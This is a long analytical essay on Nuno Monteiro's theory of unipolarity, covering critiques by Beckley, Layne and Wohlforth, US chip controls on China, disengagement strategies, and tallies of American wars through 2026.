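Beckley doubts that security and prosperity would satisfy China. It wants control of Taiwan and of disputed islands, an end to the American alliances along its coast, and safe shipping routes for its raw materials. A superpower's promise to preserve the status quo offers little to a government with such aims. Beckley adds that a nuclear deterrent may encourage limited conventional wars, since each side expects the other to avoid escalation. He also notes that the United States expelled other great powers from the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century while spending about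 1 per cent of its GDP on defence, so a small military budget does not prove that a state's aims are modest.

Monteiro replied that most balance-of-power theories assume that states put survival first. John Mearsheimer makes the same assumption and thinks American rivalry with China is almost unavoidable, so the assumption cannot be the source of Monteiro's more hopeful conclusion. If a theorist assumes instead that rising powers always want more, conflict follows from the assumption and the theory explains nothing. Monteiro conceded that a state that wanted to overturn the status quo for its own sake might build up its military no matter what the United States did.

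This answer defends the theory's logic but leaves open which kind of state China is. It also fits poorly with his claim that weak states may risk a hopeless war because they find the status quo unacceptable. He does not explain why a far stronger government with a grievance over Taiwan should be easier to satisfy. The danger of nuclear war is a good reason not to use a large army, but a weaker reason not to build one.

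Layne already counts China as a great power, and he sees its bid to dominate East Asia as the first stage of a familiar pattern, in which a state secures its own region before projecting force abroad. Monteiro answered that even if the United States left East Asia altogether, the world would still be unipolar by his definition, though that might not reassure an American government that had been driven out of the region.

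Layne also found a contradiction in the theory. If fear of nuclear war keeps China from challenging a defensive superpower, he argued, it should also keep China from challenging an aggressive one, since the war would be equally terrible. Containment also works slowly and may fail, so its target would do better to wait.

Monteiro replied that the difference lies in what the major power stands to lose by staying quiet. Peace keeps a major power safe if the superpower leaves it alone, but not if the superpower is weakening it year by year, in which case it should respond before its position gets worse. He was also surprised to hear this from Layne, who had long argued that rising powers would arm against even a benign superpower.

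Stuenkel doubts that an increasingly nationalist China would tolerate American destroyers a few miles off its coast indefinitely, or that American voters would keep paying for a worldwide military presence once their economy was much smaller than China's. According to Stuenkel, Monteiro thinks even a nationalist Chinese leader would find a global arms race too expensive.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

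Defensive accommodation works only if the rising power expects it to continue. It may doubt this because, as Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War*, a dominant state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its economic position. It may impose tariffs or sanctions after a weaker state has built its factories. A weaker state that foresees this invests less, and both sides end up poorer than they could be. If the loss is large enough, war becomes attractive, because the winner can invest without fear of interference.

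Suppose, for illustration, that a state spends *I* on investment and produces goods worth 2√*I*. A state that expected to keep everything would invest 1 and gain 1 after costs. In the model, the dominant state can bargain the weaker one down to what it could expect from fighting, so the weaker state invests as if it will keep only a share *v*, its chance of winning a war. It invests *v*², and the two states' combined gain is (1 − *v*)² below the maximum.

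In the simplest version, with two periods, war occurs when the loss in the second period is greater than the cost of war over both periods. The table assumes that the states value the second period at 0.9 times the first.

| Weaker state's chance of winning | Combined gain in peace | Loss from low investment | War follows if the two sides' costs per period total less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
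| 50 per cent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 80 per cent | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

War becomes more likely the weaker a state is, even if it expects to grow stronger. Monteiro and Debs illustrate this with the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan fought more powerful opponents. Japan lost its supply of American oil in the summer of 1941 and attacked that December.

Nuclear war would be far more destructive than any case in the table, so a contained China should be more likely to arm than to fight. This partly answers Layne, since containment can change a nuclear state's behavior without making war worthwhile.

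Monteiro and Debs say their model can apply to any pair of states. When a weak state faces a superpower, the total cost of war is usually large compared with the weak state's economy, mainly because of the damage the weak state itself would suffer. That may be why Iraq after 1991 and Venezuela after 2019 endured sanctions without starting a war. Iran came closer in 2019, when it shot down an American drone and Washington blamed it for an attack on Saudi oil plants, which Iran denied carrying out.

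They expect trade institutions to reduce the danger by making it costlier for a dominant state to single out one country. Those institutions have weakened. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

### Chip controls and China's build-up

Until about 2018, the United States kept closely to Monteiro's condition of letting rival economies grow, and it supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The first Trump administration then imposed tariffs on Chinese goods. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips, including those used to train AI systems, and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead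 as possible" in such technologies.

American officials denied that they wanted to hold back China's whole economy. China's president, Xi Jinping, accused Western countries in March 2023 of "all-round containment". By Monteiro's definition of containment, which includes limits on trade, the chip controls contain at least one industry. They have not stopped China's growth, which official figures put at 5 per cent in 2025. Washington has since loosened them, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia, capped at half the volume sold to American customers.

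If containment causes major powers to arm, China's military spending should have grown faster after 2018 or 2022. Its official military budget grew 7.1 per cent in 2022, 7.2 per cent in each of the next three years and 7 per cent in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China spent about $336 billion in 2025, against $954 billion for the United States. China has three aircraft carriers to America's eleven, and one acknowledged military base overseas, in Djibouti. It is still far from being able to sustain a war on another continent.

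The steady growth fits the arguments of Monteiro's critics as well as his own. Beckley pointed out in 2015 that China's budget had risen by 170 per cent in a decade in which the United States was accommodating China's economic growth. The rate of increase seems to have depended little on American economic policy.

China's nuclear arsenal is harder to reconcile with the theory. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This buildup casts doubt on Monteiro's assumption that a government is satisfied once it can retaliate, though it does not refute his forecast, because more warheads do not help China fight in Africa or Latin America. Chinese planners may have feared that American missile defences and precision weapons could leave them too few missiles to strike back, in which case they were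 still pursuing survival. Or they may want the warheads to protect China during a war over Taiwan.

The chip controls came too late to have started this expansion, since satellite images had revealed hundreds of new missile silos by the summer of 2021. The earlier tariffs may have contributed.

According to the American foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, the political scientist Dale Copeland is similarly unsure about China's build-up, which he thinks could be either aggression or the predictable behaviour of a rising power that wants security and resources. He also argues that American economic containment of the Soviet Union began the Cold War and that lifting sanctions helped to end it. If he is right, Monteiro's warning about containment applies to nuclear-armed rivals, though the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949.

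China's most effective answer to American pressure has been economic. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons, and it restricted their export in April 2025 and again that October. On 30 October Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended the newer restrictions for a year and the United States lowered some tariffs. In his theory, Monteiro considers only whether a contained power will arm, but a power that can retaliate through trade can take Layne's advice and play for time.

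### Would a contained power protect weak states?

Containment could still end extreme self-help if it led a major power to sponsor weak states. A major power has less to lose from a quarrel with the superpower if the superpower is already restricting its trade. If it also builds forces that can fight far from home, it could come to a weak state's aid.

Even an unreliable sponsor could prevent an attack. In the earlier example of preventive war, attacking was worth 0.20 more to the superpower than waiting. Suppose that attacking also brought a 2 per cent chance of war with a sponsor, in which the superpower would lose ten times the stake. That risk would reduce the expected value of attacking by 0.20, removing the advantage.

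The protected state would also have less need for nuclear weapons. But it might take more risks, and any war that did break out could bring in a nuclear power. A superpower that expected a sponsor to appear might attack before it did.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies have frozen about $300 billion of Russian reserves and restricted much of Russia's trade. This has given Russia a stronger motive to sponsor America's enemies, and it has helped North Korea the most. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on Pyongyang. That June the two countries signed a treaty promising military help "without delay" if either was attacked. North Korea supplied artillery shells and, by South Korean estimates, about 15,000 soldiers for Russia's war.

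Russia's promise to defend North Korea looks like it ended extreme self-help for one of Monteiro's own examples, but North Korea was already a major power by then. Russia also shares a border with North Korea and needed its shells. Iran, which the United States was more likely to attack, had supplied Russia with drones since 2022 but received no such promise.

Iran received diplomatic help and some weapons. In September 2025 Russia and China proposed delaying the return of United Nations sanctions by six months, but lost the vote nine to four. During the war of 2026, American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia was passing Iran the locations of American ships and aircraft. In March both Russia and China abstained when the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, though in April they vetoed a resolution on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Neither sent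 forces to defend Iran. Intelligence can make a war harder for the superpower, but this help came too late to deter the attack.

Russia and China gave Venezuela less help. Russia signed a partnership treaty with Maduro in May 2025 that did not commit it to defending Venezuela. A Chinese envoy met him in Caracas on 2 January 2026, hours before American forces captured him. Both governments condemned the raid but did nothing to reverse it. Four days after the raid, American forces seized an oil tanker in the North Atlantic that had adopted a Russian flag during the pursuit, and Russia only protested.

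Monteiro's doubts about major powers as protectors have held up well, although partial containment of both Russia and China should have made them more willing to protect weak states. Russia's army was busy in Ukraine, and China could do little near Venezuela even if it wanted to. China also had a trade truce to preserve, which gives some support to the idea that economic ties restrain a potential sponsor. The three cases cannot show whether China would have behaved differently with a larger navy and no truce.

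Wars against weak states can also undermine accommodation. Monteiro lists raw materials among the flows that an accommodating superpower must not disrupt, and China was buying more than 80 per cent of the oil Iran exported in 2025. When the United States blockaded Iranian ports in 2026 to coerce a minor power, it also cut off part of a major power's oil supply. The Chinese navy did not try to break the blockade, but Chinese planners now have a stronger reason to want a navy that could.

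## Withdrawing from other regions and the wars that permits

A superpower could avoid wars like the one with Iran if it stopped trying to shape other regions. Monteiro thinks this strategy, called disengagement, is the only one that could keep a sole superpower out of frequent wars with minor powers. He attaches two demanding conditions to it, and he expects other states to keep fighting one another.

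### What a full withdrawal requires

A superpower disengages from a region when it stops interfering with the balance of power there. Monteiro writes that this requires it to leave its alliances, withdraw its promises of protection and bring its forces home. It cannot leave its own region, so the United States would remain involved in the Western Hemisphere even if it disengaged everywhere else.

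To stay out of wars, the superpower has to leave every region except its own. If it leaves only some, weak states everywhere can still see how it treats defiant states in the regions where it remains. It also has to leave each region completely, because even one guarantee involves it in local quarrels, and the state it opposes in such a quarrel still has no sponsor.

If the superpower fails to meet either condition, Monteiro counts its policy as a selective form of defensive dominance that is harder to predict than the full version. After such a partial withdrawal, weak states still prepare for an attack, while the superpower does less to restrain their neighbours.

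Suppose that a ruler values his hold on power at 100 and could make it safe with a weapons programme whose drawbacks he puts at 10 on the same scale. He will start the programme if he sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the superpower will overthrow him. If a partial withdrawal lowers his estimate from 30 per cent to 15 per cent, he will still start the programme.

Whether a war follows also depends on the superpower's incentive to attack, which Monteiro's argument neglects. A superpower that no longer protects a weak state's neighbours loses less if that state builds a bomb. Preventing the bomb is then less likely to be worth a war, so by the logic of preventive war the superpower should attack less often. A partial withdrawal could therefore lead to fewer wars against weak states even if as many of them were arming as before.

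Even a full withdrawal might not reassure weak states, because a sole superpower can always come back. The bombers that struck Iran's Fordow plant in June 2025, for example, took off from Missouri. Closing bases and ending alliances would still be more convincing than a promise of restraint, because rebuilding them would take years.

### How an abandoned region behaves

Monteiro treats each region the superpower has left as a small international system of its own. He explains wars there with older theories about the number of leading states, as John Mearsheimer summarizes them.

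| Leading states in the region | Why wars happen |
|---|---|
| One | The strongest state fights neighbours that refuse its terms, for the same reasons as a sole superpower does |
| Two | A leading state that falls behind has no strong ally to turn to, so deterrence is more likely to fail. The two also concentrate on each other, which raises tension |
| Three or more | More states compete. Several can gang up on one before it finds allies. Governments misjudge one another's strength more easily, and each may leave the work of stopping an aggressor to the others |

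Israel is the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, so under Monteiro's classification the region would have one leading state if the United States withdrew. South Asia would have two, India and Pakistan.

Monteiro expects regions with one leading state to be rare and unimportant, because even a superpower that had withdrawn would feel threatened if one state dominated a major region. In the article he adds that such a state would count as the superpower's equal and end unipolarity. His later reply to Layne about East Asia contradicts this and fits his definition of a great power better.

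Scholars disagree about whether regions are more peaceful with two leading states or with several. Monteiro avoids the question by claiming only that both kinds of region would see considerable conflict. That claim does not show that a region would have more wars after the superpower left than before.

The United States has never withdrawn from every region since 1989, so Monteiro had no case to test and relied on the predictions of foreign-policy analysts. Stephen Rosen expected nuclear proliferation and arms races in Asia and the Middle East. Robert Lieber thought that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could build nuclear weapons quite quickly, and that major wars in the Middle East were conceivable. Niall Ferguson foresaw "an anarchic new Dark Age". Some opponents of withdrawal feared these outcomes, but their predictions are not evidence that the outcomes would occur.

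Africa after 1994 is the closest thing to a test of Monteiro's expectation that minor powers will fight one another when no great power disciplines them. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of soldiers. From 1998 the armies of Rwanda, Uganda, Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These wars fit the expectation, but Ethiopia and Somalia had also fought a large war in 1977–78, when both superpowers were competing for influence in the region. The United States was on good terms with both Ethiopia and Eritrea in 1998 and tried to mediate within weeks of the first clashes, so it is unclear what a more engaged superpower would have done differently.

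### Restraint and deep engagement

Most American critics of engagement propose a much smaller withdrawal than Monteiro's disengagement. The best-known proposal is in *Restraint* (2014), by Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He would take the United States out of NATO's military command over about ten years, reduce its forces in the Middle East and East Asia, and hold military spending to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. The United States would keep control of the seas, the air and space so that it could return if one state threatened to dominate Europe and Asia.

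Taliaferro notes in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues that Monteiro's conditions seem stricter than Posen's. By Monteiro's definitions, Posen's strategy of restraint resembles offshore balancing and belongs under defensive dominance. If Monteiro is right about partial withdrawals, restraint would permit more regional wars without freeing the United States from wars of its own.

Posen argues that American protection encourages allies to spend too little on defence and to take risks they would otherwise avoid, which he calls "reckless driving". Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth had answered earlier versions of this argument in *Don't Come Home, America*, published in the winter of 2012/13. They defend "deep engagement", the policy of keeping American security commitments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. They cite TongFi Kim's finding that governments usually write alliance treaties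 so that an ally cannot drag them into a war. Clear cases of an ally doing so are almost impossible to find. When Taiwan moved towards independence in the 2000s, for example, the George W. Bush administration publicly opposed the move while continuing to deter China.

Brooks and colleagues concede that a country with forces all over the world has more opportunities to use them. But they point out that the critics' case rests mostly on one war.

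| American wars from 1990 to about 2011 | Share of American casualties | Share of budget costs |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, from 2003 | 67 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Afghanistan | 27 per cent | 26 per cent |
| All others, including the Gulf War and Kosovo | 3 per cent | 10 per cent |

They thought the United States would avoid another Iraq, just as it had avoided large expeditionary wars between Vietnam and the end of the Cold War. They were partly right, because it has not occupied another country since. But it has fought Iran and seized Venezuela's president, so the memory of Iraq seems to have affected how the United States fights more than whether it fights. The table also measures only American losses, which are a poor guide to how often a superpower will attack weak states or how much those states will suffer.

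Brooks and colleagues make a better point against Posen when they argue that the United States would still be tempted to intervene after a withdrawal if it could strike from a distance. Posen would have the country keep that ability. He could answer that it would have fewer reasons to strike in a region where it had fewer allies.

In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Layne argues that the United States would benefit from withdrawal whatever happened to the international system, even without peace, because it would pass the costs and risks of security to the states it protects. By his figures, in 2010 the United States produced about 18 per cent of the world's output and accounted for just over 40 per cent of the world's military spending. Brooks and colleagues reply to such arguments that economists have found almost no evidence that military spending slows growth. Monteiro agrees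 with Layne that withdrawal would spare American forces, but they differ partly over how much Washington should care about wars among other states.

### What American troops and alliances do

Two studies by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used statistics to examine the effect of American troops abroad. *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, by O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues, compared the location and number of American troops since the Second World War with the record of wars and lesser disputes. Where American troops were nearby, wars between states were less likely and allies started fewer disputes, but threats and displays of force were more common and the United States started more disputes. When a country hosted many American troops, potential adversaries started more serious disputes, though these stopped short of war.

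*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) compares the effects of different types of forces, using disputes from 1946 to 2010. It finds the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as tank units, stationed near the threatened country, and little or no evidence for ships and aircraft. Light ground forces inside the threatened country were associated with more disputes, though this result depends heavily on Japan.

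They also studied crises in which the United States sent forces. About two-thirds of all international crises since 1946 grew into major clashes or wars, but just over a quarter did when American forces arrived, and none did when the United States sent ground troops. The comparison is based on roughly two dozen deployments, and Washington may have chosen crises that it expected to control. Threatened countries that received American help were also no more likely to achieve their aims than those that did not.

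Offshore balancing relies on bringing forces back when they are needed, but Frederick and colleagues note that the United States could generally send ground troops only where it already had considerable forces and facilities. A superpower that had closed its bases would find it hard to repeat the results.

One of their case studies shows how a superpower defending the status quo can avoid a war. In October 1994 Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait, the United States rushed forces to the Gulf, and Iraq pulled back. In 1990, by contrast, the United States had given no clear warning before Iraq invaded. Frederick and colleagues conclude from Iraqi records that Saddam Hussein's government feared ground forces more than air strikes because only ground forces threatened to overthrow it. But the threat of overthrow that deterred Iraq in 1994 also gives weak states a reason to seek nuclear weapons.

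Neither study proves that troops prevent wars. Governments may send troops where they expect trouble, which would make troops seem to cause conflict, or keep them in places that are already stable, which would make them seem to prevent it. The Cato Institute, which favours withdrawal, objects that RAND's model cannot account for other reasons wars between states have become rarer since 1945. Both studies come from RAND's Army-funded research centre, and the Army has an interest in the finding that ground forces deter best.

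The evidence on alliances is similarly divided. Brooks and colleagues cite a study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds covering nearly two centuries, which found that defensive alliances deter attacks and do not make their members more aggressive. In 2015 Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers compared states before and after they formed such alliances and found no general deterrent effect. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* includes the argument that American alliances are likely to fail where conflict is most likely and are mostly unnecessary elsewhere. An average across all alliances cannot settle whether that argument is right, because it mixes the dangerous cases with the safe ones.

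Allen, Flynn and Vandusky-Allen (2015) offer some support for Monteiro's warning about partial withdrawal. They found that most states spend a larger share of their income on defence when the United States increases its forces in their region, but only if they host few of those forces themselves. A superpower that leaves some countries but stays in their neighbours could therefore encourage the ones it withdrew from to arm.

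### Could a president do it?

Taliaferro argues in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues that the United States has invested so much in its position that only something like an economic collapse could make a president attempt a complete withdrawal.

Monteiro agreed. He had included the strategy because his theory covers any sole superpower, and he thought the theory could explain why Washington avoids it. After a withdrawal, other powers would arm against one another, and their new forces would eventually erase the American lead. He also wanted readers to doubt promises that withdrawal would bring general peace.

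His explanation assumes that presidents weigh these costs much as he does. Congress can also obstruct withdrawal, as it did in December 2025 when it barred the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless the administration first justified the cut.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

Congress was reacting to an administration that said it wanted to do less abroad. The Trump administration wrote in its National Security Strategy, published in early December 2025, that the United States would stop "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". It professed a "predisposition to non-interventionism" and put the Western Hemisphere first.

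| Region | Stated aim | Conduct in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Hemisphere | Restore American "preeminence" and move forces there | Seized Venezuela's president and pressed Denmark to give up Greenland |
| Europe | Make Europeans mainly responsible for their own defence, and end the idea that NATO will always expand | Withdrew a brigade from Romania but stayed in NATO |
| Middle East | Stop letting the region dominate foreign policy | Bombed Iran in both years, blockaded its ports and gave Qatar a new guarantee |
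| East Asia | Deter a war over Taiwan, with allies paying more | Kept its alliances with Japan and South Korea |

None of this is disengagement by Monteiro's definition, though policy in Europe comes closest to a partial withdrawal. In the Western Hemisphere, the United States tried to change both alignments and borders in its own favour, which is offensive dominance. For several weeks in January 2026, Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland by force from Denmark, a NATO ally. On 21 January he dropped that threat and the tariffs he had threatened to impose on European countries that opposed him.

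European governments have begun to arm, as Monteiro would expect. Germany's military spending rose by 28 per cent in 2024, and in June 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in March 2025 that Poland should consider its nuclear options. Russia's invasion of Ukraine prompted this build-up before Trump returned to office, so doubts about American protection are only part of the cause. According to 19FortyFive, an American defence news site, RAND researchers have warned that withdrawing troops from Europe could weaken deterrence there.

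It is harder to show that the United States now restrains other regions less. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Thailand and Cambodia fought in July and again in December, but no American withdrawal preceded either conflict. In July Trump threatened to suspend trade talks with Thailand and Cambodia, and they agreed to a ceasefire within days. This suggests that a superpower can restrain minor powers without stationing troops among them, though the December fighting shows that the ceasefire had settled little.

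In the Middle East, the United States took on new commitments. Israel bombed the Qatari capital, Doha, on 9 September 2025, although Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region. Three weeks later Trump signed an order stating that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security.

The Trump administration attacked Iran twelve weeks after it published its strategy. This fits Monteiro's claim that an incomplete withdrawal makes the superpower harder to predict, since a weak state that had relied on the strategy would have been badly misled. Iran's leaders had little reason to rely on it, because the administration had already bombed their country in June.

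## Whether unipolarity is really the cause

Since the Cold War, presidents of both parties have fought weak states despite very different stated strategies. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro recalls that he noticed the wars over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq all came after the United States had lost the one rival that could restrain it, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. Some of his critics think other causes explain those wars better. Others think the period has been so peaceful that there is little to explain.

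### What Monteiro counted

Monteiro's article compares three periods, using a standard academic list of wars since 1816. The Correlates of War Project's *COW Website Typology of war v4*, which contains the list's rules, defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 people in battle within twelve months. Monteiro measures time in great-power years, counting each calendar year once for every great power that existed in it, so a year with two great powers counts twice.

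| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–89 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years spent at war | 143 (18 per cent) | 14 (16 per cent) | 13 (59 per cent) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Wars per calendar year | 25 per cent | 7 per cent | 18 per cent |

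The last row is not in the article. Monteiro describes 4.2, 3.4 and 18.2 per cent as the chance that a war involving a great power would break out in any given year, but that is true only of the unipolar period, when there was one great power. Before 1945 there were about six at a time, and wars involving at least one of them broke out about every four years, more often than under unipolarity. His figures show that the United States has fought much more than the average great power used to, but not that wars involving great powers have become more frequent.

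The unipolar figures all come from one country and four wars. The Gulf War and Kosovo account for two of the thirteen years at war. The other eleven are 2001 to 2011, when American troops were fighting in Afghanistan, a period that includes the whole Iraq War. If the United States had left Afghanistan at the end of 2001 and never invaded Iraq, the share of years at war would be 14 per cent instead of 59.

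Whether those eleven years belong in the count depends on the definition of inter-state war. Under the rules in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees, 2023), a war between states can become another type of war when the parties change. On that reading, the inter-state wars in Afghanistan and Iraq ended soon after their governments fell, and the years of fighting insurgents belong in a different category. Monteiro uses the project's list but also counts the years of both occupations.

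He has good reason to count the years spent fighting insurgents, since the United States would not have been fighting them if it had not invaded. But the same rule should apply to earlier great powers. His total of 14 years for the Cold War matches four calendar years in Korea, nine in Vietnam and one for the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. It leaves no room for the Soviet war in Afghanistan from December 1979 to February 1989, which would raise the Cold War share from 16 to 28 per cent. His pre-1945 figure also leaves out the colonial wars that Britain and France fought against peoples outside the recognised system of states, though some of those wars resembled the American war in Afghanistan.

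### The United States alone

A fairer comparison follows one country through both periods. The table counts the calendar years in which the United States was fighting a war, first including the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, then counting only fighting against another state.

| Period | Years | At war, with occupations | At war with another state | New wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–89 | 44 | 13 (30 per cent) | 13 (30 per cent) | 2 |
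| 1990–2011 | 22 | 13 (59 per cent) | 4 (18 per cent) | 4 |
| 1990–2026 | 37 | 24 (65 per cent) | 5 (14 per cent) | 5 |

The Correlates of War list stops in 2007, so the last row required some judgement. It includes the 2026 war against Iran, which was surely large enough. It leaves out the strikes of June 2025, because American forces fought for less than a day and Iran's official toll of just over 1,000 dead included civilians. It also leaves out the bombing of Libya in 2011, which scholars usually treat as intervention in a civil war.

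The United States has spent about twice as much of its time at war since 1990 as it did during the Cold War if the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq are counted, and less than half as much if they are not. Whether unipolarity looks more or less warlike than the Cold War therefore depends on how one treats those two long insurgencies.

The number of new wars does not depend on how long each one lasted, so it is better evidence for Monteiro. The United States entered two wars in 44 years and then four in the next 22, a yearly rate four times as high. But six wars is a small sample. If unipolarity made no difference and the wars fell at random across the 66 years, four or more would land in the last 22 about one time in ten. Extending the period to 2026 weakens the pattern, since five or more of the seven wars would land in the later years by chance about one time in six.

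Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked the list against its own rules and found that more than 30 per cent of its 95 wars needed a correction to the participants, the outcome, who started the war or whether it was a war at all. Such errors matter less for the four recent wars, which are well documented, than for the nineteenth-century rates that Monteiro compares them with.

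Monteiro accepts much of this. He wrote in the article that the unipolar era was too short to test his theory, and he told his reviewers that comparing the war-proneness of different systems was "futile" because wars are so rare. He thought an answer would need decades, if not centuries, of further data. Yet he used the comparison to show that there was a puzzle, and he repeated a version of it in the roundtable, saying that the last quarter century accounted for about ten per cent of American history but more than thirty per cent of the country's time at war.

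### The most peaceful system ever?

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, objected to the figures more strongly than to the theory, calling Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Monteiro says he is not assessing how peaceful unipolarity is compared with other systems, but a few pages later he calls it "the most conflict prone of all the systems". Wohlforth listed the usual measures of war, which are the number of wars, the number of people killed, a state's chance of being at war, military spending relative to the economy, and an individual's chance of dying in war. By all of them, he wrote, the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century.

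Monteiro had already answered part of this in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could tell how much of the fall in deaths was due to the number of great powers, and suggested that some of it came from the American decision to spend heavily on equipment to keep casualties low.

Wohlforth's claim also looks weaker now on some of his own measures. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that tracks armed conflict, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. The risk of dying in battle is still far below its level during the Korean War. Most of the 61 conflicts were civil wars in which the United States had little or no part, so the increase gives little support to Monteiro's argument either.

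The two men disagree less than their language suggests, because a world can be safer for most people while its strongest state is at war more often.

Wohlforth's harder question is about the occupations, which account for nearly all the casualties and costs of American wars after 1990. Iraq and Afghanistan soon had internationally recognised governments that agreed to American help against insurgents. Monteiro's theory explains why a superpower and a defiant government may go to war, but it does little to explain why the superpower then spends ten or twenty years fighting people who do not govern anything.

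Unipolarity could still be part of the answer, because insurgents with no great power behind them do less damage. The Soviet army lost about 15,000 dead in nine years in Afghanistan, fighting guerrillas whom the United States supplied with money and anti-aircraft missiles. The American military lost about 2,400 in twenty years there. A government can keep up a war for much longer at the American rate of losses. American troops also had better medical care and often fought in smaller numbers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

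### Is a large power gap enough?

Beckley argues that unipolarity has little to do with these wars. In his view, the commitment problem arises between any strong state and any weak enemy, however many great powers there are. The United States and the Soviet Union both clashed repeatedly with minor powers during the Cold War, when each faced a rival superpower.

He also thinks that a superpower without a rival has less reason to punish defiance in small countries. Monteiro replied that the lack of a sponsor makes the commitment problem worse, partly because the superpower can attack without risking a war against another great power.

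Beckley and Monteiro can both be right about the direction of these effects, so the question is which effect is larger, as an invented example shows. Suppose the superpower would lose 5 units in a war against a weak state. If a rival great power sponsors the weak state, there is also a 2 per cent chance of a great-power war in which the superpower would lose 1,000, which raises its expected loss to 25. If the rivalry makes the dispute worth 100 to the superpower, that loss is 25 per cent of what is at stake. Once the rival is gone, the expected loss falls to 5, which is a smaller share than before as long as the dispute is still worth more than 20.

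In this case Beckley is right only if the superpower's interest in the dispute falls by more than four-fifths when it loses its rival. If the chance of a great-power war was only 0.2 per cent, a fall of about 30 per cent is enough. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous sponsors were and how much rivalry inflated the importance of small countries, and neither man estimates these.

The Cold War offers evidence that rivalry between great powers can both cause wars against minor powers and limit them. The United States fought its longest war of the period, in Vietnam, largely because it feared that losing there would damage its position against the Soviet Union and China. But China had entered the Korean War in late 1950, and fear that it would intervene in Vietnam too kept American ground troops out of North Vietnam. Soviet protection also probably saved Cuba's government, since the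 United States promised not to invade as part of the settlement of the 1962 missile crisis.

Cuba lost its sponsor in 1991 and remained hostile to Washington, yet the United States did not invade it in the three decades that followed. This looks like the weak interest Beckley describes. Monteiro could answer that Cuba took no territory and started no nuclear programme, so neither of his routes to war applied.

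American troops invaded Panama in December 1989, two years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The operation was too small for the Correlates of War list, but it suggests that the United States did not need to be the only superpower to overthrow a weak government, at least near home.

### Temptation, politics and presidents

Layne agrees with Monteiro that unipolarity leads to wars but thinks Monteiro has missed the simplest reason, which is that a state with overwhelming force and nobody to restrain it is easily tempted to use that force, especially when it expects to lose little by doing so. Layne calls this the "unipole's temptation" and points to American interventions in Panama, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo. He thinks the United States had never seen a vital interest in any of these places except Panama.

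He also gives a reason why a sole superpower might care about small countries, which bears on Beckley's objection. To stop allies such as Germany and Japan from building their own nuclear weapons, the superpower has to convince them that it would fight for them, and fighting wars in unimportant places is one way to do that. Such wars may also deter possible challengers. In 2005 Donald Rumsfeld said that Afghanistan and Iraq had given any country inclined to make mischief "a very recent, vivid example" of what the United States could do.

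Monteiro answered that Layne's idea of temptation is close to his own idea of offensive dominance, but that Layne doesn't say when a superpower will choose that strategy. If wars came from a dominant state's unchanging nature, he argued, they should occur at a constant rate. He also objected that Layne leaves out the weak state, which has to refuse the superpower's demands for there to be a war.

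His objection about constants also applies to unipolarity. The United States was the only superpower in 2000, when it was not at war with any government, and in 2003, when it invaded Iraq. Monteiro needs something else to explain the difference. In his reply to Taliaferro, he says the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Washington to expect more harm from staying on the defensive in the Middle East, so it changed strategy. It changed back after a decade in which the wars had cost more than it expected.

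This account is reasonable, but the lack of a rival plays a small part in it. Having no rival removed an obstacle, but a terrorist attack and then the cost of two occupations drove American policy. Taliaferro wanted the theory to include domestic politics, but Monteiro replied that the variables it already had were enough for a brief account of the record.

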